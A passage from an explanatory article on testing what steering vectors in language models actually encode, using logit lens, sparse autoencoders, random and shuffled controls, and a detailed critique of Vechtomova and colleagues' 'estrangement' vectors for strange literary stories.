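Reaching a conclusion takes several of these tests. If a vector has the same effect across languages or media, that is evidence that it encodes more than wording. It could still encode a genre, since a horror vector could produce cellars in German text and in pictures.

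The vector may also encode a mixture of all three. Matching the paired texts on one property and recomputing the vector shows how much of the effect depended on that property. Matching the wording takes some care, because words such as "seemed" and "perhaps" also make events doubtful. Removing them from the eerie texts would remove part of the mode of representation too. Pairs that express a contradiction in plain words avoid this problem.

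### Reading the vector with the logit lens

The logit lens gives each token w the score u_w·v, where v is the steering vector and u_w is the token's vector in the output layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those that v would make more likely if no later layer processed it.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried this on vectors from fine-tuning rather than from text pairs. They trained a small set of extra weights in one layer of Gemma 3 12B to make the model always choose the safe option, or always the risky one, in invented scenarios. The extra weights added nearly the same direction to the activations everywhere, and the researchers averaged these additions into a steering vector.

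For the safety vector at layer 22, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages. When the researchers checked risk and safety vectors at layers 20 to 29 in the same way, the share of recognizable words tended to be higher at layers where training had worked better. The tokens gave no clear meaning for vectors from other tasks, in which the model had to work out which city or mathematical function a code name stood for.

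Even the successful reading needs caution, because the safety vector's top ten words also included "clarinet", and all ten scores lay between 0.07 and 0.08. A person who knows what the vector is supposed to encode will easily overlook that word. It is safer to mix the word lists from several vectors, including random ones, and ask someone who doesn't know which vector produced each list to match the lists to properties.

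The lens also doesn't show what the later layers do with the vector. The emotion vectors described earlier worked best a few layers before the emotion's name appeared in the lens. For an eerie vector, a list with "ghost" and "cellar" would support the genre hypothesis, and a list of archaic words would support the surface-style hypothesis. An unreadable list would fit all three hypotheses, because few words are specific to contradiction and doubt.

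### Comparing the vector with known directions

Another way to inspect a vector is to make separate vectors for features it may encode, such as formality, length or horror vocabulary, and measure its cosine similarity with each. For example, a similarity of 0.6 with the formality vector means that 36% of the original vector's squared length lies along the formality direction.

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, so a similarity of 0.2 is far above chance. But vectors computed from real activations can be similar for reasons unrelated to their concepts, so vectors for several unrelated properties give a better baseline than random directions.

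High similarity to a confound is good reason to suspect that a vector encodes the confound, but low similarity doesn't rule this out. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from different random starting points, and the vectors had low similarity to one another. They also had low similarity to the obvious alternative, the average activation at the function's real name minus the activation at its code name.

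Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared the difference of means with a first principal component computed from the same 50 pairs. They tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores of the steered texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that hardly affected the scores would also give similar averages, so this result shows equal effects only if both vectors clearly raise the scores above those of unsteered text.

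### Splitting the vector into parts

A sparse autoencoder seems well suited to identifying a vector's ingredients, since many of its features have a recognizable meaning. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why feeding a steering vector into an ordinary sparse autoencoder gives misleading results. In simplified form, the network computes the strength of a feature as

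f = max(0, w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is the direction the feature responds to and b is a fixed offset. During training, the network sets b to compensate for what all activations have in common. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes this common part, so b no longer has anything to compensate for. The steering vector is also much shorter than an activation, which makes w·h small and leaves b to determine most of the result.

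To show this, Mayne and colleagues entered a corrigibility vector from Gemma 2 2B and then a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same. The strongest had a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros, so the result gave almost no information about corrigibility. Scaling the vector up to the length of an activation didn't help, because the common part was still missing.

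The formula also can't return a negative value, although a steering vector can push against a feature as well as towards one. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side, and the network would give them a value of zero. Some also make a different feature appear to be present. For example, one feature that was active mainly on the negative prompts pointed nearly opposite to another (cosine similarity −0.82), so the network marked the other as present, although it was rarely active on either side.

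Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The inputs are then ordinary activations and the differences can be negative, but the errors of the two decompositions can add up. Hiramatsu and colleagues, whose method was described earlier, instead use a sparse autoencoder trained on the activation differences.

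In one of their experiments, the positive texts were questions and answers about medical research, and the negative texts were general instructions and answers. The autoencoder learned 16 directions and used about four of them for each difference. The descriptions of these directions were based on how Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered ten general instructions when steered. The researchers then checked each description on 128 other instructions and kept the directions that were related to the medical texts, fitted their descriptions and did not duplicate one another.

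Four directions survived at layer 20 of Qwen. A language model named the most prominent addition to the steered answers, and the table gives examples.

| Vector | Description | Examples of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | A mixture | Mouse models, immune signaling, fuel consumption in heavy traffic |
| Direction 1 | Cell signaling and gene regulation | Gene transcription, a signaling pathway |
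| Direction 2 | Treatments and procedures | Catheterization, drug dosing |
| Direction 3 | Research studies and findings | Scientific studies, inconclusive evidence |
| Direction 4 | Diseases and complications | Diabetes, liver cirrhosis |

Three of the directions concern topics, while the research direction is closer to a convention of medical writing. Someone analyzing the eerie vector would also want to separate what the texts are about from how they are written.

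The researchers measured each vector's consistency by comparing the additions it produced across 128 instructions. The average similarity between the additions was 0.205 for the difference of means and 0.329 for the four directions. Some of this improvement could come from discarding inconsistent candidates, so they also applied the same selection to 16 randomly chosen differences. Only two passed in this setting, with an average similarity of 0.187. Across all eight combinations of model, layer and dataset, 36 learned directions passed, compared with 13 random differences.

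The split is not unique. Singular value decomposition, a standard method that requires no training, found three directions at the same layer, with a higher consistency of 0.452 but partly different meanings. Retraining the autoencoder with another random seed gave six directions instead of four, mostly on similar themes, though one of them produced "fabricated factual details". Learning more directions also tends to give finer concepts, so the number of directions found depends partly on how many the method is set to learn.

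The vectors used to describe the directions at this layer were 80% as long as a typical negative activation, which is very strong steering, and some answers turned into repetitive gibberish. Language models wrote the descriptions, scored them and made the final selection, without human labels to check them against. The selection would also work poorly for the eerie vector, because it can discard subtle changes of tone that are hard to describe or unrelated to a subject. Not every literary technique has its own direction, either. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* found a single feature for defamiliarization, which makes familiar things strange, but none for narration that merges with a character's thoughts.

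### Testing the vector's effects on text

The most direct test of a vector's scope is to use it on topics and tasks that its pairs did not contain. New prompts on the old topics aren't enough, since a vector made from twenty pairs about haunted houses will probably work on another prompt about a haunted house. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter test. It computes a creativity vector from 50 pairs of short-story prompts, then applies it at negative, zero and positive strength to two other standard creativity tasks, which are listing unusual uses for everyday objects and listing words that are as unrelated as possible. A vector that encodes only the conventions of creative prose would do little to improve a list of unrelated words.

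For prose, the scoring should distinguish between the three hypotheses. The researcher can ask how unusual a text's words are, which stock subjects it mentions, and whether a reader can say what happened, instead of asking how eerie it is. The researcher can also have a model paraphrase both the steered and unsteered texts in plain language before readers compare them. If the difference disappears, it was probably in the wording. The paraphrasing model needs instructions not to resolve contradictions, or it may remove the effect under study.

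Reversed steering tests whether the effect depends on the vector's direction or only on disturbing the model. Let s(α) be the average score at strength α. The change at +α splits into two parts:

directional part = (s(α) − s(−α)) / 2

common part = (s(α) + s(−α)) / 2 − s(0)

If eeriness scores 3 without steering, 6 with the vector added and 4 with it subtracted, the directional part is 1 and the common part is 2. Two thirds of the increase therefore doesn't depend on the vector's direction. The risk of such an increase is considerable for eeriness and doubt, because any strong disturbance can make text strange. The scale needs room both above and below the unsteered score, since subtracting the vector can't lower a score that is already zero.

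Steering with a random vector of the same length is another check for general disturbance. One random vector is too few, since directions differ in their effects. The probability that the real vector does better than all of 19 random ones by luck is at most 1 in 20.

However, a steering vector can easily beat random vectors if the model responds to only a small share of all directions. Beating them shows that the vector contains something that affects the model, which could still be a confound. Controls that test a specific rival explanation are more informative. In the experiments with word-guessing clues, Wang and colleagues used the difference between two word embeddings as a control, scaled to the same length as their steering vector. It changed the text about equally whether or not the sentence was related to the target word, so it had little of the intended steering effect.

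Vectors for other concepts are also useful controls. Zeng and colleagues found that a vector for image resolution also shortened generated text, so they tested other vectors, which shortened it much less.

### An apparent repair of logical reasoning

A vector can pass several of these tests and still encode the wrong thing. Yuan and Vlachos showed this with a vector that seemed to repair the reasoning of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one of the models described earlier that almost always answered "entailment", even when two statements contradicted each other.

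| Example | Correct answer | Accuracy without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie, so Alice is taller than Charlie | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, so Alice is next to Charlie | Contradiction | 0% |

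The researchers computed a vector from 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs on contradictions, scaled it to length one, and added it at layer 13 of 16 with a strength of 1.5. Accuracy rose to 100% on the two kinds of contradiction. The other two kinds of input showed no side effects because the researchers applied the vector only to the contradictions, which requires knowing the right answer in advance.

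Their audit, called Cross-Rule Transfer, has four steps:

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to all questions about those rules.
3. Count the new errors and note which answer the model gives instead.
4. If accuracy stays high, the result supports a real repair. If it falls and most errors are the target answer, the vector is pushing that answer.

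On 500 entailment questions, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model answered "contradiction" twice before steering and 298 times after. The result varied by less than a percentage point across five random samples of questions. With a vector computed as a principal component, accuracy was 44.2%. A vector made from the model's failures on ordinary sentences from a standard dataset reduced its accuracy on those sentences to 35.4% for rules it had mastered.

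Three further tests show how the vector worked. In the first, the researchers added it only at the token where the model commits to its answer, and this reproduced the full repair. Adding it only during the written reasoning repaired nothing, so the vector was not improving the steps that led to the answer.

Next, they replaced the vector with a fixed bonus of 3 points on the score of the target label. On three other reasoning tests of 100 questions each, the bonus and the vector gave identical accuracies of 50%, 29% and 46%. This is limited evidence that the two work alike, because both made the model answer "contradiction" to every question. On the first test, accuracy was 50% before and after steering, but the model now got all 50 questions it had answered correctly wrong and the other 50 right.

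Random vectors and vectors at right angles to the original, all of equal length, did not change the answers. The original vector therefore passed this control, even though it had not repaired any reasoning. But a vector computed after shuffling the labels "correct" and "incorrect" also produced the apparent repair. Shuffling should leave only a small, accidental difference between the two averages. That difference probably lay mostly along the direction in which the runs varied most, from one answer label to the other, and scaling it to a fixed length restored its full effect. Shuffled pairs are therefore a useful control, but the researcher should record the vector's length before rescaling it.

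The audit is strong evidence that the vector pushed the model toward an answer label at the tested strength. Its effect at lower strengths is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but they report 100% accuracy on the full set of questions for strengths from 0.25 to 1, which would mean that the model answered both kinds correctly. They also did not measure the cosine similarity between the vector and the label direction in the output layer, although they recommend this check. The correct runs came from prompts with worked examples, so the vector may also encode the presence of examples.

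Researchers can test an eerie vector in the same way, by steering a model while it summarizes a simple news report or puts events in order, tasks it already does well. The vector behaves like a surface style if only the wording changes, and like a genre if the content changes too, for example if footsteps appear in a report on road repairs. Researchers can also replace steering with a fixed bonus on the words it makes more common, as with the label bonus. If this reproduces the effect, the vector may do little more than make those words more likely.

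### Why behavior can't identify a unique vector

Even a vector that passes every behavioral test isn't necessarily the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a version of this claim for small changes to an activation. If o(h) is the list of output scores that the later layers compute from the activation h, then

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each number of the activation on each output score. Suppose there is a direction v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

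J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors produce the same output. In the model with three numbers per activation, suppose that the third has no effect on later layers. The vectors (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.51. With (3, 0, 50), it is 0.06. We cannot tell from the output which of these vectors is the direction for cheerfulness.

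The argument depends on the approximation, which becomes less accurate as the steering gets stronger. For smooth functions, the error grows roughly with α². For example, some layers rescale the activation by its length. Adding an ignored component at right angles to the activation and 10% as long increases the total length by only 0.5%. If the component is as long as the activation, the total length grows by 41%, and rescaling shrinks everything else to about 71% of its former size, so the component now affects the output.

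J also changes from prompt to prompt, so an exactly equivalent vector needs a v₀ that the later layers ignore on every prompt. More varied tests are likely to leave fewer such directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the ignored directions make up 86–94% of the space, but they base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts, not on J. With one activation per prompt, the activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, however the model uses the rest. Adding a direction along which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect.

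Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, that many different vectors can have similar effects on one measured trait even if their other effects differ. Adding random directions at right angles to the steering vector changed the average trait scores by less than a fifth of a standard deviation for all five traits in both models. But adding one of these directions moved the scores for the next token 85–105% as far as the steering vector itself had in Qwen2.5 3B, and 54–84% as far in Llama 3.1 8B. The additions therefore changed the output in ways that mostly did not affect the trait classifiers' scores.

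None of this makes steering less effective, as Venkatesh and Kurapath point out. The behavioral tests of the three hypotheses also remain valid. If v and v + v₀ produce the same text in every situation, then either both change the wording or both change how events appear, and the tests will give the same result for each vector.

To find out whether the model uses the direction on its own, the researcher needs evidence from activations without steering. The vectors (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 5) steer identically but give different readings for texts whose activations differ in the third number. Suppose unsteered activations lie further along v whenever the model reads or writes eerie passages on new topics, in both plain and literary language. That would be evidence that v tracks eeriness in the model's own processing. High readings on ordinary ghost stories alone would not show whether v encodes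 the mode of representation or the genre.

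## A worked case: vectors from plain and estranged literary passages

Vechtomova and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write stories in which ordinary things become strange. They wanted to give artists raw material to react to, like the stained walls Leonardo da Vinci advised young painters to study.

The literary critic Viktor Shklovsky called this effect defamiliarization, or estrangement. He argued that art should make people see familiar things as if for the first time. Vechtomova and colleagues modeled their texts on the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. In Tarkovsky's *Solaris*, for example, rain falls inside a cabin and a father doesn't react. Tarkovsky and Lynch never explain such events. Fantasy and science fiction also show impossible things, but the reader learns the rules of the invented world and the strangeness wears off.

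The researchers therefore claim that their vectors encode "abstract perceptual modes", such as unstable identity or time that contradicts itself, rather than genre conventions. In the terms used earlier, the vectors would encode a mode of representation.

### Sixty pairs of passages

The researchers wrote five sets of 12 pairs with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. In each pair, a plain passage describes a scene blandly, and a literary passage describes the same scene with richer imagery and one kind of estrangement. The two passages differ in length by at most 15%.

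| Set | What becomes strange |
|---|---|
| Contemplative | Ordinary things, through long and close attention |
| Lynchian | A familiar scene in which something is wrong |
| Lost Highway | Who a person is, and how places fit together |
| Stalker | A landscape that responds to people |
| Solaris | What is real, with memories taking physical form |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated all 120 passages from 1 to 5 on seven scales. One was indeterminacy, or openness to several readings. Another was syntactic estrangement, which covers broken or unusual syntax, including sudden shifts from "she" to "I" and sentences that undermine their own logic.

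| Scale | Plain | Literary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrangement | 1.03 | 4.42 | 3.39 |
| Indeterminacy | 1.09 | 4.14 | 3.05 |
| Originality | 1.00 | 3.98 | 2.98 |
| Register | 1.00 | 3.47 | 2.47 |
| Imagery | 1.75 | 3.01 | 1.26 |
| Syntactic estrangement | 1.00 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Coherence | 4.97 | 4.73 | −0.24 |

Vechtomova and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly encodes estrangement, because the gap in ratings is larger for estrangement than for register. But the ratings describe the texts, and the differences in activations may not be proportional to the differences in ratings. A change of register affects nearly every word, while an impossible event may take up one sentence. Register could therefore make up most of the vector despite its smaller gap in ratings.

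### Why layer 13

The researchers averaged each passage's activations over its last 32 tokens. They then computed the average difference between the literary and plain passages at each of the 32 layers and compared the layers on four measures.

| Measure | Where it peaked |
|---|---|
| Length of the average difference | The final layers |
| Length relative to the size of the activations | The early layers |
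| Consistency, the cosine similarity between pair differences in the same set | Layer 13, at 0.654 |
| Alignment, the cosine similarity between different sets | Layer 13, at 0.741 |

They set aside the first measure because it mostly tracks the size of the activations, and the second because early layers give high values for any contrast. The other two measures both gave layer 13, about 40% of the way through the model.

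At a consistency of 0.654, 12 pairs are enough to give a stable vector, as calculated earlier. But a shared change of register could produce the same stability. Such a change would also align the five sets, even if their kinds of estrangement had nothing in common.

This sweep compared the geometry of the activations and did not test which layer steers best. A separate experiment makes the choice more plausible. For its creativity vector, *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* chose the layer where steering had the largest and most consistent effect on new stories, which was layer 14 in the same Llama model.

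Vechtomova and colleagues combined the five sets into one composite vector, scaled it to length one and added it to every token the model generated. A constant push made the stories degrade into repetition, so they let the strength fade. At token t, they multiplied α by

s(t) = ½(1 + cos(πt/200))

for the first 200 tokens, and by zero after that. At α = 6, the push starts at length 6, falls to 3 by token 100 and reaches zero at token 200. The stories run to 400 tokens, so the model writes the second half without steering, although its attention still draws on the steered first half. A strength of 6 here is therefore milder than a constant strength of 6 in another study.

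### A second contrast that holds register fixed

The plain and literary passages differ in both register and estrangement, so the researchers wrote more pairs to separate the two. In each new pair, both passages are literary, but something impossible happens in only one. The researchers call the vector from the original pairs first-order and the vectors from the new pairs second-order, though "literary vector" and "impossibility vector" are easier to remember.

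The Lynchian and Solaris sets each contain 12 new pairs. The impossible events in the Lynchian set include a duplicate suitcase and a reflection that acts on its own. In the Solaris set, the text of a dead person's letter changes, and someone imperceptibly replaces a husband. Register averaged 2.45 on one side of the pairs and 2.68 on the other, and imagery averaged 3.17 and 3.21. Estrangement averaged 4.12 in passages with the impossible event and 1.88 in those without it.

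The new pairs are well matched in register, which is the strongest part of the design. But they are less literary than the original pairs, whose literary side averaged 3.47 for register.

Consistency and alignment for these pairs both peaked at layer 14, at 0.457 and 0.503. If the Lynchian and Solaris sets were two samples of the same kind of pair, the earlier formula for comparing two halves of a dataset would predict a similarity of about 0.91 between their vectors. The actual similarity was 0.503, so the two vectors encode substantially different things. It was also well below the 0.741 for the original sets, as expected if register had caused part of their alignment. That comparison is rough because the lower figure comes from only two sets with different texts.

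### Steering with one vector

The researchers tested the literary vector on 15 prompts at strengths from −8 to 8. Up to a strength of 6, register rose from about 1.8 to 3.3 and imagery from about 2.8 to 3.5, but estrangement hardly changed. It appeared only at the highest strengths, as the stories started becoming incoherent.

| Strength | Estrangement | Syntactic estrangement | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
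| 2 to 6 | 1.2–1.6 | 1.0 | 4.0–4.6 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | about 2.7 |

At strength 6, the model described a coat that hung in a closet "like a ghost of another era" and smelled of pipe tobacco. The sentence is ornate, but nothing strange happens in it.

Subtracting the vector produced flat prose. In a story about returning to a childhood home, the unsteered model compared a memory to shattered glass. At −6, the character parks her car and smells fresh-baked cookies. Vechtomova and colleagues see the difference between adding and subtracting the vector as evidence that it is a meaningful direction. General disruption alone wouldn't explain this difference, but most of it is in register and imagery. Estrangement was already near the bottom of its scale, so subtracting the vector could lower it only slightly.

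The sudden change between 7.5 and 8 may have little to do with estrangement. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered the same model with a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. Below a strength of 5, the feature had almost no effect. At around 7 to 9, about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, the tower began to appear in the answers and fluency dropped abruptly.

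Louapre also found that the typical length of an activation in this model is roughly equal to the layer number. At layer 13, strengths of 7.5 to 8 would be about 60% of that length. The two setups differ, since Louapre kept the strength constant, but the similar thresholds suggest that the model's behavior changes little until the added vector reaches a certain size and then changes quickly, whatever the vector encodes.

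The impossibility vectors did not work alone at any strength. Below 6, the stories were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Between 6.5 and 7, a few odd phrases appeared in otherwise bland prose, and above 8 the model repeated itself. Themes from the pairs still appeared in the repetitions. The model wrote about buildings reflected in other buildings with the Lynchian vector, and "The street light is a copy. She is a copy." with the Solaris vector.

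### Steering with both vectors

Vechtomova and colleagues then added the literary vector at layer 13 with a strength of 6 and an impossibility vector at layer 14 with a strength between 2 and 5. When the impossibility vector's strength was 3 to 4.5, estrangement was generally between 2.0 and 3.3, compared with about 1.6 for the literary vector alone at strength 6. Coherence generally stayed above 2.7, its value with the literary vector at strength 8.

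The stories also read differently. One about waiting for public transit contains the lines "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now." The words are simple and each sentence is grammatical, but they can't all be true. In a hospital story, the narration shifts from third person to first within a paragraph: "A single figure sat in the chair. I sit here." Syntactic estrangement rose gradually with the second strength, reaching 2.5 to 3.0 when that strength was 5. At that setting, some stories degenerated into repetitive phrases like "The sound of the sound of the sound."

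The researchers' favorite example comes from the childhood-home prompt. A woman stands at the edge of a cliff, staring at the cliff, and then the model writes, "They said the cliff was not there." The main text attributes this passage to the Lynchian vector, but the appendix lists it under a composite vector at layer 14 with a strength of 5, so it is poor evidence for what the Lynchian vector does.

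Register fell as estrangement rose. This surprised the researchers, but the pairs may explain it. If the paper lists the register scores in the same order as the estrangement scores, the impossible passages were slightly plainer than their partners (2.45 against 2.68), so the vector would push slightly towards plain prose. Repetition and short, broken sentences could also lower the register.

A language model scored all of these stories, and the choice of model doesn't seem to affect the scores much. When GPT-4o rated the same 204 outputs, its rankings correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.94 for register, 0.77 for estrangement and 0.68 for coherence. The small number of stories is a bigger weakness. Fifteen prompts at 11 strengths make 165 outputs for the literary vector alone. If these are among the 204, only 39 remain for all the other conditions, and a range such as 2.0 to 3.3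 is based on few stories.

### A second model, prompted stories and six readers

The researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B. The best layer was 14 of 32 for the literary vector and 17 for the impossibility vector. Steering with the literary vector again raised register first and estrangement later, and steering with both vectors together again produced estrangement with more coherence.

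The change came at strengths of 4 to 6 in Mistral, compared with 6 to 8 in Llama. Vechtomova and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can absorb less disturbance, but the two models are nearly the same size, at 7 and 8 billion parameters. Mistral's activation vectors may instead be shorter, which would make the same strength a proportionally larger change. The replication shows that the result isn't peculiar to Llama, but it can't rule out confounds in the text pairs, because it used the same pairs for both models.

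To test whether an instruction could produce the same kind of prose, the researchers tried three, which asked for stream of consciousness, experimental prose and fragmented prose. The prompted stories scored higher for syntactic estrangement than those steered with both vectors (3.78 against 2.44), but used familiar devices such as ellipses, sentence fragments and a lowercase "i". Claude Opus 4.6 then read the scoring model's reasons for its ratings, without knowing which stories they referred to. It found that the reasons for one group described broken punctuation and sentence boundaries, while those for the other described grammatical sentences that contradicted one another.

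This shows a real difference between the two groups of stories, but it doesn't show that prompting can't do what steering does. All three instructions called for disrupted or experimental writing. A fair comparison would have used an instruction to write plain, grammatical sentences in which impossible things happen and nobody notices.

Six people, two of them practicing artists and four computer science graduate students, read 16 stories without knowing how the researchers had made them.

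| Stories | Average strangeness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Both vectors | 3.75 |
| Prompted | 3.46 |
| Literary vector only | 2.04 |
| No steering | 1.42 |

Average coherence was between 4.25 and 4.92 in every condition, so readers had little trouble following the steered stories. Their comments support the distinction between the two kinds of strangeness. They pointed to events in the stories steered with both vectors, such as a woman who wore no shoes "because she had not expected to stand", but mentioned lowercase letters, layout and rambling in the prompted stories.

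In four direct comparisons, readers chose the story steered with both vectors as the stranger one 16 times out of 24. All six readers chose it for the childhood home and for laundry, three chose it for public transit, and only one chose it in the fourth comparison. With four pairs of stories, the result depends heavily on which stories the researchers picked.

### Perceptual modes or genre conventions

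The matched pairs are good evidence that surface style isn't the whole explanation. The impossibility vectors come from pairs of passages with nearly the same register and imagery. Adding these vectors changed what happened in the stories and lowered the register, whereas a vector for ornate prose would have raised it.

The effect on mundane topics is evidence against the vector simply encoding genre. Steering increased estrangement in stories about laundry and public transit, and in the bus story the strangeness concerned the bus and its timetable, with no haunted house. But the two prompts printed with the paper both ask for short stories, where strange events are always possible, so steering a recipe or a news summary would be a harder test.

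Vechtomova and colleagues also stress that the stories contain disruptions absent from all the pairs, such as the shift from "a single figure" to "I". They attribute these to a conflict between one vector that steers towards coherent literary prose and another that destabilizes the reality it describes. The disruptions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A difference of means can't contain something that neither side of the pairs has, so the person shifts must come from how the model responds to steering. That response could be a meaningful extension of unstable identity or just damage. The literary vector alone also produced syntactic estrangement of 2.8 once its strength reached 8.

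The literary vector's effects are more direct evidence against the claim. Its pairs differed more in estrangement than in register, but at moderate strengths it raised register by about 1.5 points and estrangement by at most 0.4. The vector may contain other things, but its first effect is to make the model's language more literary.

The appendix stories steered with the impossibility vectors don't fully support the researchers' claim that the steered stories contain none of the literal content of the pairs and "no physical doubles". In one, a character named Emily meets someone who is also Emily. In another, an empty bus shelter is "a perfect reflection of her face". The Lynchian pairs contain reflections and a childhood double, and the Lynchian vector on its own had already produced reflections.

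Doubles and reflections are also stock elements of uncanny fiction, so a vector that encodes the genre would produce these echoes. A few examples don't show how common they are. It would be easy to count reflections, copies and doubles in all the steered and unsteered stories, and the counts would show whether the vectors add these motifs to stories on every topic.

A companion paper, *Is It Happening?* (Vechtomova, 2026), gives evidence on whether the strangeness is a mode of perception or a malfunction. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the first 150 words of 12 stories steered with both vectors and 12 prompted stories, scoring each opening five times on a scale from 1 (clearly crafted) to 5 (entirely unanticipated). The steered stories averaged 2.60 and the prompted ones 1.53.

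| Term in the judge's reasons | Steered, of 60 | Prompted, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| "Literary fiction" | 57 | not reported |
| "Surreal" | 21 | 5 |
| "Accidental" | 12 | 0 |
| "Malfunction" | 7 | 0 |
| "Contradictions" | 6 | 0 |
| "Glitch" | 5 | 0 |
| "Losing coherence" | 5 | 0 |

Vechtomova values this loss of control because it lets something arise that nobody designed. It is also a reason for caution about what the vectors encode, because the judge read some of the text as a model going wrong, and a vector with no meaning can also cause that. But most of the judgments don't use these words, and the human readers found the stories easy to follow. The judge also nearly always classified the stories as literary fiction, which fits a shift in presentation better than a shift toward the conventions of horror or fantasy.

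The defamiliarization feature mentioned earlier gives some independent support for a direction of this kind. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found it using 12 pairs of texts. Each pair expressed the same content once in familiar cultural shorthand and once defamiliarized, with no emotion words in either version. At layer 15 of the same Llama model, the feature produced defamiliarized text in 7 of 10 tests, without also producing the other literary technique they studied. The paired texts probably also differ in wording, so the feature supports a separable direction for defamiliarization but doesn't show that this direction is independent of style.

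### The missing control

The main text of Vechtomova and colleagues' paper reports no test with random vectors, so general disturbance of the model could still explain the results. Scoring the text with language models may not distinguish such disturbance from the intended effect. When Presa and de Oliveira steered with a randomly chosen feature, the output was incoherent, and their panel of language models labeled it "confusion" in six cases out of seven.

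Adding a second vector also makes the total push larger. The following calculation is not in Vechtomova and colleagues' paper. Both vectors have length one before scaling. If they are at right angles, strengths of 6 and 4.5 combine to a push of length

√(6² + 4.5²) = √56.25 = 7.5

At a strength of 7.5, the literary vector alone scored 3.8 for coherence and 2.5 for estrangement, which is within the range of 2.0 to 3.3 that the researchers report for both vectors together. Adding the impossibility vector at a strength of 3 brings the total length to 6.7. The tests of the literary vector alone jumped from 6 to 7.5, so they skipped almost exactly the range of total lengths in which the combination worked. Some of the apparent benefit of the impossibility vector could therefore come from stronger steering of any kind.

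The calculation is only approximate, because layer 14 alters the first push before the second arrives. It also depends on the angle between the vectors, which the paper doesn't report. If their cosine similarity is ρ, the total length is

√(56.25 + 54ρ)

The original literary passages also contain estrangement, so ρ may well be positive. If ρ were 0.14, the total length would be 8.0. At that length, the literary vector alone scored 3.5 for estrangement but only about 2.7 for coherence. The combination would then look better than a single vector of equal length because it kept more coherence.

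Another experiment shows why vectors need to be the same length when they are compared. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) mixed vectors for the film directors Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese in a 14-billion-parameter model. At the highest strength, the mixtures produced much more fluent text than either vector alone. Perplexity, which is high when the unsteered model assigns a text low probability, was about 8 to 9 for the mixtures, 28 for Spielberg and 20 for Scorsese. The researchers attribute this to length, since an equal mixture was only 80% as long as either vector. Without that calculation, the gain could have been mistaken for a creative interaction between the two styles.

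However, vectors of equal length can have different effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) subtracted three features at once from the activations of a small Qwen model and compared the result with random directions that distorted the activations about equally. Subtracting the features produced placeholder codes in 7 of 72 outputs, including recipes. The random directions produced them in only 6 of 2,400, although they also reduced the variety of words. The direction of a change to the activations can therefore determine what kind of damage it does. The length calculation is a reason to doubt the result, but only an experiment can show whether the impossibility vector has an effect of its own.

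That experiment would keep the literary vector at layer 13 with a strength of 6 and replace the impossibility vector at layer 14 with a set of control vectors. Let v be the literary vector and r a random vector of length one at right angles to it. Each control is

ρv + √(1 − ρ²) r

The random vector r has length one and the same cosine similarity with v as the impossibility vector, so the total push is equally long. Testing at least nineteen random choices of r would show how much estrangement any such push produces. Further controls should come from pairs of literary passages that differ in something possible, such as the weather. The literary vector alone also needs testing at 6.5, 7 and 7.5.

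Readers who don't know the conditions should then mark where events contradict each other and where only the language breaks down. If the controls produce as many contradictions as the impossibility vector at the same level of coherence, the vector is just disturbing the model, and the content of the second set of pairs hardly matters. If only the impossibility vector produces them, the contradictions depend on its direction.

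The vector could still be a direction for uncanny fiction. To test that, the researchers could write new pairs with the same motifs on both sides. For example, in one passage, a traveler finds a second suitcase identical to her own and learns that a stranger bought the same model. In the other, the second suitcase contains the clothes she is wearing, and she closes it and goes to dinner. A vector from such pairs would contain little that is specific to suitcases or doubles. If steering with it still made the model write about buses that are both late and early, the claim about perceptual modes would have much better support.

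## What other experiments show about style, genre and abstract content

Few researchers have tried to separate surface style from genre and abstract content. But many have made vectors for writing habits, genres or emotions, and unintended changes in the steered text often show what else those vectors encode.

### Style and authorship

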